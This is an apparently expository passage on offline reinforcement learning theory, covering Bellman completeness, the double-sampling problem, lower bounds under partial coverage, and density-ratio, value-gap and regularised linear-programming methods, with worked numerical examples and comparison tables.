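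They compared the two regressions on language-model responses to 800 training prompts, with rewards from three existing reward models. With 512 labelled responses per prompt, difference regression reduced the greedy policy's loss by 9.7%, 13.0% and 24.0%. This is consistent with part of the misfit being common to all responses to a prompt. But most of the loss remained, and the experiment does not separate misfit that varies between responses from error due to the limited number of prompts.

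Differencing does not fix the example with one function, because the misfit is 0 for a1 and 1 for a2, which gives the estimated difference between the actions the wrong sign. The pessimistic policy still works, because its proof uses only the bound κ on the centred error. With κ = 0.0995, the exact centred error, the scores are 0.49 for a1 and 0.01 for a2.

### Norms, multipliers and required knowledge

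The table gives each method's multiplier on approximation error when data is unlimited. All rows describe one-step problems except the last two, which omit constants.

| Algorithm | Norm of ε | Multiplier | Required knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least squares, greedy policy | L2(μ) | √C_π + √C_all | None |
| Version-space pessimism | L2(μ) | √C_π + √C_all | None |
| Version-space pessimism | Sup-norm | √(2C_π) + 1 | Upper bound on ε |
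| Density-ratio penalty | L2(μ) | 2√C_π | μ and an upper bound on ε |
| Filter with cutoff b | L2(μ) | √C_π + 1/√b, with q added to the bound | μ and a choice of b |
| Direct reward regression, greedy policy, misfit depends only on context | L2(μ) | 2√2 √(C_F − 1) | None |
| Direct reward regression, centred penalty, misfit depends only on context | L2(μ) | 2√2 √(C(π*) − 1) | Behaviour policy and an upper bound on ε |
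| Version-space pessimism, many steps | Worst admissible occupancy for realizability, L2(μ) for completeness | √C_π/(1 − γ) | Upper bound on ε_real |
| Version-space pessimism, many steps | L2(μ) for both | (√C_π + √C_all)/(1 − γ) | Upper bound on ε_μ |

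## What does Bellman completeness buy, and when is it not enough?

Bellman completeness lets a learner estimate how badly a function violates the Bellman equation when each record contains only one next state. Without it, a wrong function can fit the data as well as the true one. Even with completeness, an algorithm that approximates only Q* can fail under single-policy coverage, because knowing Q* almost exactly is not always enough to choose a good policy.

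### The double-sampling problem

For a record (s, a, r, s'), the temporal-difference error of f is f(s, a) − r − γ f(s', π). Averaged over the rewards and next states that can follow (s, a), it equals the Bellman error of f at that pair. But the average of its square also contains a variance:

E[ ( f(s, a) − r − γ f(s', π) )² ] = ( f(s, a) − (T^π f)(s, a) )² + Var( r + γ f(s', π) )

The variance depends on f, so minimising the squared temporal-difference error favours functions whose values differ little between possible next states, even if those values are wrong.

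Suppose every state has only one action. The start state gives no reward and leads to "win" or "lose" with equal probability. Win gives a reward of 1, lose gives 0, and the episode then ends. With γ = 0.9, the true value of the start state is 0.45. In the data, 90% of records come from the start state and 5% from each of the others. The table compares the true value function Q with a function k that wrongly assigns "lose" a value of 1. The last two columns show the loss after subtracting the smallest regression loss that any function in a helper class achieves on the same labels.

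| Function | Start | Win | Lose | Squared temporal-difference error | Corrected, helpers Q and k | Corrected, helpers Q, k and m |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q | 0.45 | 1 | 0 | 0.182 | 0 | 0 |
| k | 0.9 | 1 | 1 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.05 |

The error of 0.182 for Q comes entirely from variance in the next state's value, which is sometimes 1 and sometimes 0. For k the next state's value is always 1, so there is no variance, and its mistake affects only 5% of the records. A learner that minimises the uncorrected loss therefore chooses k and gives the start state twice its true value.

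If the learner had two independent next states from the same state-action pair, it could multiply the two temporal-difference errors instead of squaring one. For Q, each error at the start state is 0.45 or −0.45, and the product of two independent errors averages zero. A simulator that can return to an earlier state can supply both samples, but offline algorithms usually have to rely on the correction.

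The correction is again exact only if the helper class contains the backup, which here is T^π f. The backup of k is m, with values 0.9, 1 and 0. Without m, the best helper for k's labels is k itself, because Q is wrong by 0.45 at the common start state. As a result, k ties with Q. Adding m breaks the tie, and the three functions form a Bellman-complete class because the backup of m is Q. Realizability alone does not prevent the mistake, since the class without m also contains the true value function.

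### Coverage and realizability without completeness

Foster, Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2021) proved in *Offline Reinforcement Learning: Fundamental Barriers for Value Function Approximation* that no algorithm can guarantee learning from a reasonable amount of data given only good coverage and realizability. Liu, Snyder and Wei (2026) note in *On the Complexity of Offline Reinforcement Learning with Q\*-Approximation and Partial Coverage* that this lower bound applies even when the class contains Q^π for every policy and the data cover every policy. For linear classes, Foster and colleagues also show that the gap between online and offline learning can be arbitrarily large with a constant number of features.

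The barrier they call over-coverage involves unusual data. Jia, Rakhlin and colleagues (2024) explain in *Offline Reinforcement Learning: Role of State Aggregation and Trajectory Data* that the data in these constructions either include trajectories that no policy can produce or show only the first two steps of each episode. Two steps can be enough to bound the concentrability coefficient in a discounted problem, but not in one with a fixed number of steps H, where the data must cover every step.

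Jia and colleagues therefore asked whether more natural data would help. They distinguish three formats:

- General data contain separate transitions, with any distribution over states and actions at each step.
- Admissible data also contain separate transitions, but their distribution at each step matches the occupancy of one behaviour policy.
- Trajectory data contain whole episodes from one behaviour policy.

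Whole episodes are the most informative form of data, because a learner can always split them into transitions but cannot rebuild them from transitions. Yet Jia and colleagues prove that even with whole episodes, estimating the value of a given policy can require a number of samples exponential in H. Their hard problems have two actions, a small function class that contains the policy's Q-function, and a density ratio for the policy that is at most polynomial in H. The theorem concerns evaluating one policy, so it does not by itself rule out finding a good policy.

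The difficulty comes from states that have the same value under every function in the class but lead to different next states. In a large state space, each state probably appears in the data only once, so the learner cannot tell such states apart and must pool them. Suppose states 1 and 2 are such a pair, where state 1 always leads to state 3 and state 2 always leads to state 4. The evaluated policy visits only states 1 and 3, while the data contain state 1 in 10% of records at one step and state 4 in 1% of records at the next.

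The policy's density ratio is at most 10. But in the pooled data, the combined state leads to state 4 in 90% of cases, while only 1% of records show state 4, so the ratio is 90 at a state that the policy never visits. Jia and colleagues call the corresponding quantity the aggregated concentrability coefficient, and show that the upper and lower bounds on the worst-case sample size both depend on it. Pooling errors can compound over many steps. In one of their examples with admissible data, the ordinary coefficient is of order H³, while the aggregated one is exponential in H. They then convert hard problems with admissible data into hard problems with trajectory data.

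Stronger coverage can replace completeness. A 2021 paper by Xie and Jiang uses the push-forward coefficient to learn while assuming only that the class contains Q*. This coverage condition is close to the early coefficient C(μ), which requires the data to cover the next state after any state and action. Jia and colleagues show that the aggregated coefficient is never larger than the push-forward coefficient.

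Completeness also does not have to hold exactly. Jia and colleagues list a condition by Zanette (2023), called β-incompleteness with β < 1, among those that have made polynomial sample sizes possible. The corrected loss shows how a limited violation can be harmless. Suppose that for every f, some helper function is at most β times as far from T^π f as f is, in L2(μ). With unlimited data, the corrected loss is then at least (1 − β²) times the squared Bellman error, and so

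RMS_μ(f − T^π f) ≤ √( corrected loss / (1 − β²) )

The violation raises the bound by about 15% when β = 0.5 and multiplies it by about 7 when β = 0.99. In the example without m, no helper is closer to the backup of k than k itself is, so β = 1 and the inequality gives no information.

### Two conditions with one name

"Bellman completeness" refers to two assumptions that support different guarantees. Xie and colleagues assume that, for every policy π in Π, F contains Q^π and also contains T^π f for every f in F. We can call this evaluation completeness. Chen and Jiang's analysis of fitted Q-iteration instead uses optimality completeness, in which F contains T f for every f in F. The only value function F must contain is then Q*.

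If Π contains the greedy policy of every function in F, evaluation completeness implies optimality completeness, because T f equals T^π f when π is greedy for f. The converse does not always hold, because optimality completeness constrains only one backup of each function f, T f, whereas evaluation completeness constrains T^π f for every policy π in Π.

Golowich and Moitra (2024), in *The Role of Inherent Bellman Error in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, point out that the evaluation version can be demanding for linear classes. When every state has two distinct feature vectors, requiring it for all policies is equivalent to assuming a linear Markov decision process. They call this version Bellman restricted closedness and warn that some papers use "linear Bellman completeness" for it, while others use that phrase for the optimality version.

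The choice between optimality completeness and evaluation completeness matters when the data cover only one policy. Chen and Jiang showed that optimality completeness is enough if the data cover all policies. With single-policy coverage, evaluation completeness is enough for the pessimistic algorithm of Xie and colleagues, but it remained unclear whether optimality completeness would also be enough.

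### Four functions and a hidden partition

Liu and colleagues prove that it is not. Their Theorem 1 concerns problems with a fixed number of steps H and no discounting. It provides a family of decision processes, a data distribution μ and a class F of only four functions. For every process in the family, F contains Q*, T f is in F for every f in F, and the optimal policy has a coverage coefficient bounded by a constant. But if the true process is a random member of the family, any algorithm with an average loss of at most α needs a number of records of at least order

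(1/α) · min( √|S|, 1/Δ² )

Here |S| is the number of states, which can be arbitrarily large, and Δ is the smallest difference in Q* between the best and second-best actions in any state. Δ can take any value from 0 to 1/4. Ordinary statistical bounds for this class would depend on log 4 and the coverage coefficient, but not on |S| or Δ.

Each process in the basic construction has three decisions or transitions:

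1. At the start, the learner takes action u or v. One of them pays 1 with probability 1/2 + Δ and leads to a random state in group B. The other pays 1 with probability 1/2 and leads to a random state in group A.
2. Each group has m states. Every state in group A leads to a final state s_A, and every state in group B leads to s_B, without any reward. The learner does not know in advance which states belong to which group.
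3. In the final state, the learner takes action x, y or z, and the episode ends.

The final rewards depend on whether x or y is the safe action, which differs between processes:

| Final state | Safe one of x and y | Other one of x and y | z |
|---|---|---|---|
| s_A | 1 | −2 | 0 |
| s_B | 0 | −2 | 1 |

(The negative rewards simplify the example, and rescaling brings them into the usual range.)

The best reward is 1 in both final states, so Q* is 1 at all 2m intermediate states, however they are divided into groups. Q* can vary only in which opening action is better and which of x and y is safe, so four functions represent it in every process. The class is also complete, because the backup of either possible final-step function is 1 at every intermediate state, and the backup of that constant is one of the two possible functions at the start.

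The dataset contains u and v equally often, includes intermediate states from both groups, and has only action z at the end. An optimal policy takes the better first action and then z in s_B, so its concentrability coefficient is 2. The policy earns 3/2 + Δ on average.

Since x and y never appear in the data, the learner cannot know which is safe. Guessing between them in s_A earns −0.5 on average, so taking z, which earns 0, is better. The learner then has to find the opening action that leads to s_B. Choosing the wrong one reduces the total reward by 1 + Δ, which is the final reward of 1 plus the difference Δ in the opening reward.

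The learner can identify the better opening action in two ways. It can compare the rewards of u and v, which takes about 1/Δ² records. Alternatively, it can look for an intermediate state that appears after an opening action in one record and before a final state in another. If u leads to w in one record and w leads to s_B in another, then u is the right choice. Such a match becomes likely only after about √|S| records, as in the birthday problem.

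Liu and colleagues make this precise by bounding the total variation distance between the data distributions when u is the better action and when v is. With n records at each step and m states in each group, the distance is at most 6n²/m + 4√n Δ. For n = 1,000, m = 1 billion and Δ = 0.001, this bound is about 0.13, which implies that any algorithm's average loss is at least 0.43.

In simpler problems, a learner that fails to distinguish two actions whose values differ by Δ loses only Δ. The loss is much larger here because Q* gives an action's value when all later actions are optimal. To achieve that value after the wrong opening action, the learner would need to take the safe one of x and y, and it cannot tell from the data which one is safe.

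To get the factor 1/α, Liu and colleagues add an earlier state that leads to this problem with probability 4α and otherwise to a sequence of states without rewards. An overall loss of α then allows an average loss of 1/4 within the problem. But only a fraction 4α of the relevant data comes from the problem, so the learner needs on the order of 1/α times as many records.

Trajectory data would solve the basic problem immediately, since an episode shows both the opening action and the final state. Liu and colleagues prevent this by adding layers of intermediate states. In each layer, one action keeps the process in the same group, and another pays −2 and sends it to a random state from both groups. The behaviour policy takes them equally often, so almost every episode contains at least one random move that erases the effect of the opening action. The optimal policy avoids these moves, but its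 coefficient is still at most 4 because coverage compares occupancies, not the probabilities of whole trajectories. The required number of trajectories is at least of order

(1/(α · poly(H))) · min( 2^H, √|S|, 1/Δ² )

where poly(H) is a polynomial in H. The lower bounds thus differ in the assumptions they show to be insufficient:

| Result | Function class | Coverage | Data | Task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
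| Foster and colleagues | Contains Q^π for every policy | Every policy | Separate transitions with an unusual distribution | Find a good policy |
| Jia and colleagues | Contains the evaluated policy's Q-function | The evaluated policy | Whole trajectories | Estimate the policy's value |
| Liu and colleagues | Contains Q* and is complete under T | The optimal policy | Separate transitions, or whole trajectories with the exponential limit in H | Find a good policy |

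### Why evaluation completeness avoids the problem

The guarantee of Xie and colleagues does not cover this example, because the four functions do not include the Q-functions of ordinary policies. For example, a policy that takes z in both final states has value 0 at the intermediate states in group A and 1 at those in group B. All four functions assign 1 to every intermediate state, so none equals this policy's Q-function.

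The error is large even under the data distribution. Every function in F has a Bellman error of 1 for this policy at every intermediate state in group A. If the three steps contribute equally to the data, these states make up one sixth of the records, and the L2(μ) error is at least √(1/6), or about 0.41. The bound of Xie and colleagues would include this misspecification error, so it would not guarantee a small loss.

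We could enlarge F to include this policy's Q-function for every division into groups. There are "2m choose m" divisions, and the logarithm of this number is about 1.4m when m is large, so the statistical part of the pessimistic bound would require a number of records proportional to m, far more than the √|S| in the lower bound. Evaluation completeness therefore requires the class to represent information about the process that Q* does not contain.

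### Estimating values and choosing a policy

Liu and colleagues use this example to motivate a bound that separates errors in estimating Q* from the difficulty of choosing a policy. From the data, the learner builds a confidence set of functions that might be Q*. It then considers every process M whose optimal value function is in the set. Let π_M be the optimal policy of M, and let J_M(π) be the value of policy π in M. For each M, define

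D_M = the largest squared average Bellman error, over functions in the confidence set

where the average is over the pairs that π_M visits in M. The learner then chooses a random mixture ρ of policies to minimise

max over M of { J_M(π_M) − E_{π∼ρ}[ J_M(π) ] − λ D_M }

for a chosen number λ > 0. The minimum is the decision complexity. If the confidence set contains the true Q*, the true process M* is one of the candidates in the maximum. Its term cannot exceed the decision complexity, so rearranging gives

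J(π*) − E[J(π̂)] ≤ decision complexity + λ D_{M*}

The estimation error D_{M*} involves only state-action pairs that the optimal policy visits, so it does not depend on how well the data cover the learned policy. Under optimality completeness, the confidence set can use the same corrected loss as before. With single-policy coverage, the estimation error is then at most of order H³ C_{π*} log(|F||G|/δ)/n.

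In the example with hidden groups, the estimation error is at most Δ² even if the data have not ruled out any of the four functions, because the only error along the optimal policy's path is the difference of Δ at the start. But every mixture of policies has a loss of at least (1 + Δ)/2 in some process, so the decision complexity is at least (1 + Δ)/2 − λΔ². The bound on the loss adds λΔ² back, so it is at least (1 + Δ)/2 for every λ. With Δ = 0.001, the estimation error is at most one millionth, but the bound on the loss is still at least about 1/2.

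The form of pessimism also affects which action is chosen. Suppose a one-step problem has two possible value functions, which assign the two actions values of (1, 0) and (0.49, 0.51). Some algorithms that approximate Q* choose the function whose maximum value is smallest and then act greedily. Here they choose the second function and therefore the second action, which loses 1 if the first function is correct. Comparing the lowest value of each action instead selects the first action, which loses at most 0.02. This comparison is harder in problems with many steps because Q* gives the value of an optimal policy but not of other policies. Liu and colleagues address this by considering whole decision processes compatible with each candidate for Q*.

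The decomposition allows separate assumptions for the two parts. A large value gap or a regularised objective can limit the decision complexity, while completeness or a class of density ratios can limit the estimation error. A variant of double sampling can also limit the estimation error. The data collector repeatedly draws a policy at random and records two independent transitions from its occupancy. The product of their temporal-difference errors is an unbiased estimate of the square of that policy's average Bellman error. The two transitions need not start from the same state, so this is easier than ordinary double sampling.

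Liu and colleagues use this data format for processes of low Bellman rank. In these processes, a policy's average Bellman error is an inner product of two d-dimensional vectors, one for the policy and one for the function. The data must also cover the optimal policy's vector. They prove that dropping either the paired samples or this coverage condition can make it impossible to learn from a polynomial number of samples. These guarantees assume the class contains Q*, so they do not include an approximation term.

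### Why linear classes are different

Golowich and Moitra give a polynomial-time algorithm for classes that satisfy optimality completeness and consist of all linear functions of d known features. The algorithm assumes single-policy coverage and competes with any policy that the data cover. Before their work, no such guarantee was known even for exactly complete linear classes.

The lower bound does not apply to linear classes, because completeness requires them to contain the backups of many more functions. In the example with hidden groups, a linear class that contains both possible final-step functions also contains their average. The highest value of this average is 0 in s_A and 1 in s_B, so its backup differs between the two groups of intermediate states. A complete linear class would therefore need features that distinguish the groups, and the groups would no longer be hidden.

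Golowich and Moitra also allow for misspecification. Their inherent Bellman error, ε_BE, is a sup-norm error. For any linear function of bounded size at one step, some linear function at the preceding step must be within ε_BE/2 of its backup at every state-action pair. Their coverage coefficient for a policy π is

K_π = Σ_h √( n φ̄_hᵀ Σ_h⁻¹ φ̄_h )

where φ̄_h is the policy's average feature vector at step h, and Σ_h is the sum of φφᵀ over the records from that step. When each pair has its own indicator feature, each term is at most the square root of the largest density ratio at that step. K_π therefore corresponds to √C_π, not C_π.

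Their Theorem 4.1 bounds the loss relative to a comparator π by an amount of order

(H + K_π) · B H · [ d^(3/2) √ε_BE log(1/ε_BE) + d √(log n)/√n ]

where B limits the size of the weight vectors. This omits some logarithmic factors and an optimisation error that more computation can reduce. The theorem requires ε_BE to be at most of order 1/(B²H²d³). The comparator's coefficient is the only coverage coefficient, which is possible here because the sup-norm assumption also limits errors at pairs that the learned policy visits.

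The loss scales with the square root of ε_BE, up to a logarithm, even though ε_BE is already an unsquared error. Reducing ε_BE from 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻⁶ therefore lowers the misspecification term by a factor of only about 6.7. Xie and colleagues' bound is linear in its unsquared errors, but it depends on the violation of evaluation completeness.

The square root arises when Golowich and Moitra convert one kind of completeness into the other. If ε_BE is zero, linear functions also have linear backups under policies that choose the action with the highest linear score. This can fail when ε_BE is small but positive, because a tiny change in the scores can switch the chosen action to one with completely different features, even though the maximum score changes only slightly.

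To avoid such jumps, the algorithm adds normal noise with standard deviation σ to the weights before choosing the best action. The resulting policy has a smoothly varying average feature vector, which equals the gradient of the noise-averaged maximum score. Optimality completeness makes the maximum score's expected value nearly linear in the current features, with an error of order ε_BE. Taking the gradient after smoothing turns this into an error of order ε_BE/σ, ignoring factors of d. The noise also worsens the policy by an amount that grows with σ. Setting σ near √ε_BE balances the two effects and leaves a loss of order √ε_BE.

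Golowich and Moitra prove that no algorithm can improve this rate in general. Their lower bound (Theorem 1.2) holds even with two steps, two features and four actions. For any algorithm, there is a decision process with inherent Bellman error at most ε_BE, and a comparator policy with bounded coverage, for which the algorithm's loss relative to the comparator is at least of order √ε_BE + 1/√n.

Two actions at the final step illustrate the idea of the proof. Their feature vectors are approximately (1, 1) and (−1, 1), and the reward weights are either (1, 1) or (−1, 1). The data determine only the second weight. A comparator that takes each action half the time has an average feature vector close to (0, 1), so the data cover it, and its expected reward is about 1. A greedy learner might choose an action because its second feature is larger by ε_BE. But if the unknown first weight and that action's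 first feature have opposite signs, the action's reward is almost zero.

Choosing actions at random would solve this version of the problem. Golowich and Moitra therefore add states in which the difference between the actions' second features grows in steps of order ε_BE, up to about √ε_BE. Where the difference is largest, choosing at random loses about √ε_BE compared with taking the greedy action, the one with the larger second feature. Where the difference is smallest, always taking the greedy action risks a constant loss. The process could lead to either of two neighbouring states without violating the limit on inherent Bellman error, so the learner cannot safely behave very differently in them. It therefore cannot switch from random to greedy behaviour quickly enough to avoid a loss of order √ε_BE.

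In online learning under the same assumption, the loss can be linear in ε_BE because the learner can collect data about the uncertain features. Offline, the square-root lower bound applies to some well-covered comparators, but the comparator in this construction is not the optimal policy. Golowich and Moitra leave open whether a linear rate is possible when the data cover the optimal policy.

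## Can density ratios, value gaps or a transition model replace Bellman completeness?

Most earlier algorithms need completeness to remove the variance that comes from squaring temporal-difference errors. Averaging the errors without squaring them avoids this variance, but requires a class of weight functions that includes the density ratios of the relevant policies. If the data cover only one policy, the learner also needs a value gap, a regularised objective or some other way to distinguish good actions from those that only appear as good. A class of transition models also works, but it is a stronger assumption than completeness.

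### Averaging Bellman errors instead of squaring them

Let w be a function that gives every state-action pair a weight. For a policy π, consider the average over the dataset of

w(s, a) · ( f(s, a) − r − γ f(s', π) )

Randomness in the next state averages out, so with enough data this approaches E_μ[ w (f − T^π f) ], even though each record contains only one next state. If w is the density ratio d^π/μ, the limit is the average Bellman error under d^π. By the telescoping identity, this error equals (1 − γ) times the error in f's estimate of J(π).

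In the earlier problem with the states "win" and "lose", the squared loss could not distinguish the true value function Q from a function k that wrongly gives "lose" a value of 1, unless the helper class contained k's backup. Averaging Bellman errors weighted by the density ratio distinguishes them without any helper function. The density ratio of the only policy is about 0.11 at the start state and 0.9 at the other two. The only nonzero Bellman error of k is 1 at "lose", which makes up 5% of the data, so k's weighted average is 0.05 × 0.9 = 0.045, while Q's is zero. Dividing k's average by 1 − γ = 0.1 gives 0.45, the amount by which k overestimates the value of the start state.

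The test is also weaker because errors of opposite sign can cancel. A function that swaps the values of "win" and "lose" has Bellman errors of −1 and 1 at those states, and their weighted average is zero. The function still gives the start state the right value, so the cancellation is harmless for evaluating this policy, but it can do harm when the learner uses the function to choose actions.

### Where the coverage coefficient goes

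Xie and Jiang used weighted averages to approximate Q*. Their algorithm, MABO, takes a class W of weight functions and returns

f̂ = the function in F that minimises the maximum over w in W of | average of w(s, a) · ( r + γ max over a' of f(s', a') − f(s, a) ) |

Its loss relative to the best greedy policy of F is at most

2 ( ε_avg + ε_W ) / (1 − γ)

plus a statistical term of order V_max √(C_W log(|F||W|/δ)/n)/(1 − γ) and another that shrinks like 1/n. Here C_W is the largest mean square of any weight function under μ. The approximation errors are

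ε_avg = min over f in F of max over w in W of | E_μ[ w (T f − f) ] |

ε_W = max over π of min over w of max over f in F of | E_μ[ (d^π/μ − w)(T f − f) ] |

where π ranges over the greedy policies of F. The minimum in ε_W includes weighted sums of functions in W whose coefficients have absolute values adding up to at most 1, so W can be small. For one linear class in a process whose transition matrix has rank k, Xie and Jiang show that k + 1 weight functions can make ε_W zero.

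In the bound for the squared-loss minimax algorithm, √C multiplies both the approximation error and the statistical error, while in the MABO bound, coverage appears only in the statistical term. But the squared-loss bound measures approximation error by the L2(μ) Bellman error, whereas MABO's ε_avg is the worst weighted average of the Bellman error over the weight functions in W. If W consists of the density ratios of all greedy policies, these are averages under the policies' own occupancies, and by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality ε_avg is at most √C times the smallest L2(μ) Bellman error in the value-function class.

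In the earlier two-action dataset, the true rewards are 0.5 for a1 and 0 for a2, a2 makes up 1% of the data, and W contains the density ratios of the two deterministic policies.

| Function class | L2(μ) error | Largest weighted error | Greedy action |
|---|---|---|---|
| f = (0.5, 0.6) | 0.06 | 0.6 | a2 |
| g = (0.4, 0) | 0.0995 | 0.1 | a1 |
| Only (0.5, 1) | 0.1 | 1 | a2 |

If the class contains both f and g, least squares chooses f and loses 0.5. MABO chooses g and loses nothing, and its bound is 2 × 0.1 = 0.2. MABO does better here because it checks errors under each policy's distribution. If the class contains only (0.5, 1), ε_avg is 1, which is the L2(μ) error multiplied by the full √100, so the coefficient has moved into the definition of ε.

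Leaving the ratio of a2 out of W would not help with this class. The weighted error would fall to zero because the function is correct at a1, but ε_W would rise to 1. MABO does not use pessimism, so it needs weights for every policy it might return, and a finite C_W then implies coverage of all those policies.

### Pessimism and a value gap

Chen and Jiang (2022), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning Under Value and Density-Ratio Realizability*, reduce the requirement to one density ratio. For problems with H steps and no discounting, they assume that F contains Q* and W contains the density ratio of the optimal policy π*. Their algorithm keeps every function in F whose weighted average Bellman error is at most a threshold τ at every step, for every w in W. It then picks f̂, the remaining function with the lowest value at the start, and returns its greedy policy.

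Even without a value gap, this procedure estimates the optimal value. Q* has no Bellman error, so it passes the test, and the start value of f̂ is at most J(π*). Every function that passes also has a small average Bellman error along the path of π*, so its start value cannot be far below J(π*). Estimating J(π*) within x requires on the order of C²H⁵ log(|F||W|H/δ)/x² records, where C is the largest weight.

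However, knowing the optimal value does not guarantee a good policy. In a counterexample by Chen and Jiang, going left twice earns a reward of 1, going right at the start earns nothing, and the data contain only the optimal path. A function can match Q* on that path but wrongly assign a value of 1 to going right. It passes the test and has the correct start value, but left and right tie at the start, so its greedy policy may go right and earn nothing.

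Chen and Jiang rule out such ties by requiring a minimum value gap between the best and second-best actions. Before applying the test, the algorithm discards every function whose gap in any state is below a chosen number g. Q* remains in the class if its gap is at least g in every state.

Let e be the largest average Bellman error of f̂ at any step along the path of π*, and let N be the expected number of states on that path where the greedy policy of f̂ disagrees with π*. At each disagreement, f̂ rates its own action at least g higher than the action of π*. Adding these differences to the telescoped Bellman errors gives

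J(π*) ≥ start value of f̂ ≥ J(π*) − H e + g N

The left inequality comes from pessimism. Together, the inequalities give N ≤ He/g. Each disagreement loses at most the H remaining rewards, so the loss is at most H²e/g. The data need not cover the learned policy, because the learned policy rarely leaves the path of π*.

For a loss of x, the number of records is of order C²H⁷ log(|F||W|H/δ)/(x²g²). Halving the gap therefore quadruples the data requirement.

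When the classes are misspecified and the learner sets τ with a known value of ε_F, the approximation part of the bound becomes

[ (H² + H) ε_F + H² ε_W ] / g

In this theorem, ε_W is the smallest error that any w in W makes when it replaces the density ratio of π* in average Bellman errors of functions in F. Each function with a gap of at least g has a largest weighted Bellman error and an error in the start value, and ε_F is the smallest sum of the two over these functions. With H = 10, g = 0.1 and both ε_W and ε_F equal to 0.001, the expression is 2.1, out of a possible return of 10.

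No coverage coefficient multiplies either error, but the start-value term in ε_F can include one implicitly. With the single function (0.5, 1), the weighted error for a1 is zero. The function's highest value is 1 and the optimal value is 0.5, so ε_F is 0.5 however rare a2 becomes. This is again the overestimate of the learned policy. For nonnegative weights that average to 1 on the data, Chen and Jiang show that ε_F is at most three times the smallest sup-norm distance from Q* to a function in the class, but this guarantee does not hold if the distance is measured in L2(μ).

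Misspecification also relaxes the gap condition, because the learner now chooses g. If Q* has a tie at some state, any function with a gap of g must be wrong by at least g/2 there. A sup-norm bound then has g in both the numerator and the denominator, which makes the guarantee useless. The average error may still be small if the weight functions put little weight on states with ties. Chen and Jiang also give a variant with a Lagrangian penalty that does not require the learner to know ε_F.

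### Regularised linear programming

Zhan, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Realizability and Single-policy Concentrability*, deal with ties by changing the objective. Finding an optimal policy is equivalent to a linear programme over occupancies. They subtract a penalty for departing from the data distribution and maximise

E_d[R] − α E_μ[ φ(d/μ) ]

over all d that satisfy the flow condition

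d(s) = (1 − γ) d₀(s) + γ Σ P(s | s', a') d(s', a')

The sum runs over previous state-action pairs, α sets the strength of the penalty, and φ is a strongly convex function such as φ(x) = x²/2. Introducing a multiplier v(s) for each flow condition and writing w = d/μ turns this into a maximum over w and a minimum over v of

(1 − γ) E_{d₀}[v] + E_μ[ w · ( R + γ E[v(s')] − v(s) ) ] − α E_μ[ φ(w) ]

Every part is an average that the learner can estimate from single transitions and a sample of starting states. The algorithm, PRO-RL, restricts v to a class V and w to a class W, solves the estimated problem, and multiplies the behaviour policy's action probabilities by the resulting weights. If the behaviour policy is unknown, a separate imitation step can replace it, and this step needs little data compared with the rest.

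The two realizability conditions are that V contains the regularised problem's optimal multiplier v_α and W contains its optimal density ratio w_α. Each concerns one function, whereas completeness concerns the backup of every function in a class. Chen and Jiang object that the condition on V is hard to interpret because v_α does not satisfy a Bellman equation. Zhan and colleagues show that when α is small enough, w_α is the density ratio of an ordinary optimal policy and v_α is within O(α) of the usual value function. How small α must be depends on the unknown decision process.

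Without the penalty, the algorithm can fail even with unlimited data. Zhan and colleagues give an example in which both actions at the start are optimal, but one can lead to a state missing from the data, where the learner has to guess between a good action and a bad one. The true value is 1 in every state, so the objective is the same for both starting actions. The penalty makes the best w, w_α, unique. Because φ is strongly convex, any w whose objective is within x of the maximum is within √(2x/α) of w_α in L2(μ).

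This square root explains the slow rate. Estimation errors in the objective shrink like 1/√n, so the distance from w_α and the loss relative to the regularised optimal policy shrink like n^(−1/4). Reaching a loss of x therefore takes on the order of 1/x⁴ records. Competing with the ordinary optimal policy also requires α to shrink in proportion to x, which raises the number to order 1/x⁶. Chen and Jiang need only order 1/x² records, but their result assumes a value gap.

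Zhan and colleagues measure value as reward per step, which is (1 − γ)J. With φ(x) = x²/2, the approximation part of their bound on the loss relative to the regularised optimal policy is

(2/(1 − γ)) · √( 2 [ (B + 1) ε_v + b ε_w ] / α )

Here B bounds both the density ratio of the regularised optimal policy and every function in W, and b is of order (1 + αB)/(1 − γ). The error ε_v is the sum of the mean absolute errors of the best v under the starting distribution, the data distribution and the distribution of next states in the data. The error ε_w is the mean absolute error of the best w under μ.

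The learner can sample from all these distributions, and B is the only coverage coefficient. The learned policy's coverage doesn't appear because the proof measures how much that policy differs from the regularised optimal policy in states that the latter visits. PRO-RL also uses the logged rewards directly, so in the two-action problem it has no estimated reward for a2 that could be too high. This result therefore achieves what an L2(μ) error could not for version-space pessimism.

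The drawback is that the errors enter the bound through a square root. With γ = 0.9, α = 0.1, B = 1.01 and ε_w = 0, an ε_v of 0.001 gives a bound of about 4, although the reward per step cannot exceed 1. The bound falls to about 0.13 when ε_v is one millionth. When the comparison is with the ordinary optimal policy, the best α balances a bias proportional to α with an error proportional to √(ε/α). This leaves a loss of order ε^(1/3), so making the approximation error a thousand times smaller improves the bound only tenfold.

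If the density ratio is also constrained to be at most a chosen B, PRO-RL can compete with the best policy whose density ratio satisfies that bound, even if the data do not cover the optimal policy. Chen and Jiang's guarantee has no such extension, but their coverage condition is more flexible in another way. It allows the density ratio of π* to be infinite, as long as some weight function on the data gives the same average Bellman errors as π* for every function in F.

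### Unknown gaps and regularised rewards

Chen and Jiang's algorithm needs to know a lower bound on the gap of Q*, or to try out policies online to find one. Liu and colleagues remove this requirement with their decomposition into decision complexity and estimation error. If Δ is the gap of Q* and D is an upper bound on the squared average Bellman error along the optimal path, their results bound the loss by

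H²/(2λΔ²) + 2λD

for any λ > 0 chosen in advance. With a known gap, the best λ gives 2H√D/Δ. Without one, the learner can set λ = 1/√D, and the bound becomes √D (2 + H²/(2Δ²)). Since √D shrinks like 1/√n, not knowing a small gap increases the number of records from order 1/Δ² to order 1/Δ⁴, but requires no online interaction.

A positive gap is impossible when the action space and Q* are continuous, because some actions are almost as good as the best one. For linear functions, Liu and colleagues replace the gap with a curvature condition: an action's value must be lower than the best action's by at least a constant times a power of the distance between their features. They also require nearby actions to have similar values under every policy.

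Uehara and colleagues (2023) kept the Q-function but added a regulariser to the reward, which makes the best action probabilities unique and smooth. According to Liu and colleagues, this method needs on the order of 1/x⁴ records, depends polynomially on the number of actions, and requires data from the regulariser's reference policy. Liu and colleagues reduce the number of records to order 1/x² and remove the other two restrictions.

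The rate from Uehara and colleagues bounds the loss in ordinary reward, while the rate from Liu and colleagues bounds the loss in regularised reward. The regularised objective is flat at its maximum, so a policy that differs from the optimal one by a small amount u loses only about u². Ordinary reward need not be flat at its maximum, so the loss can be proportional to u.

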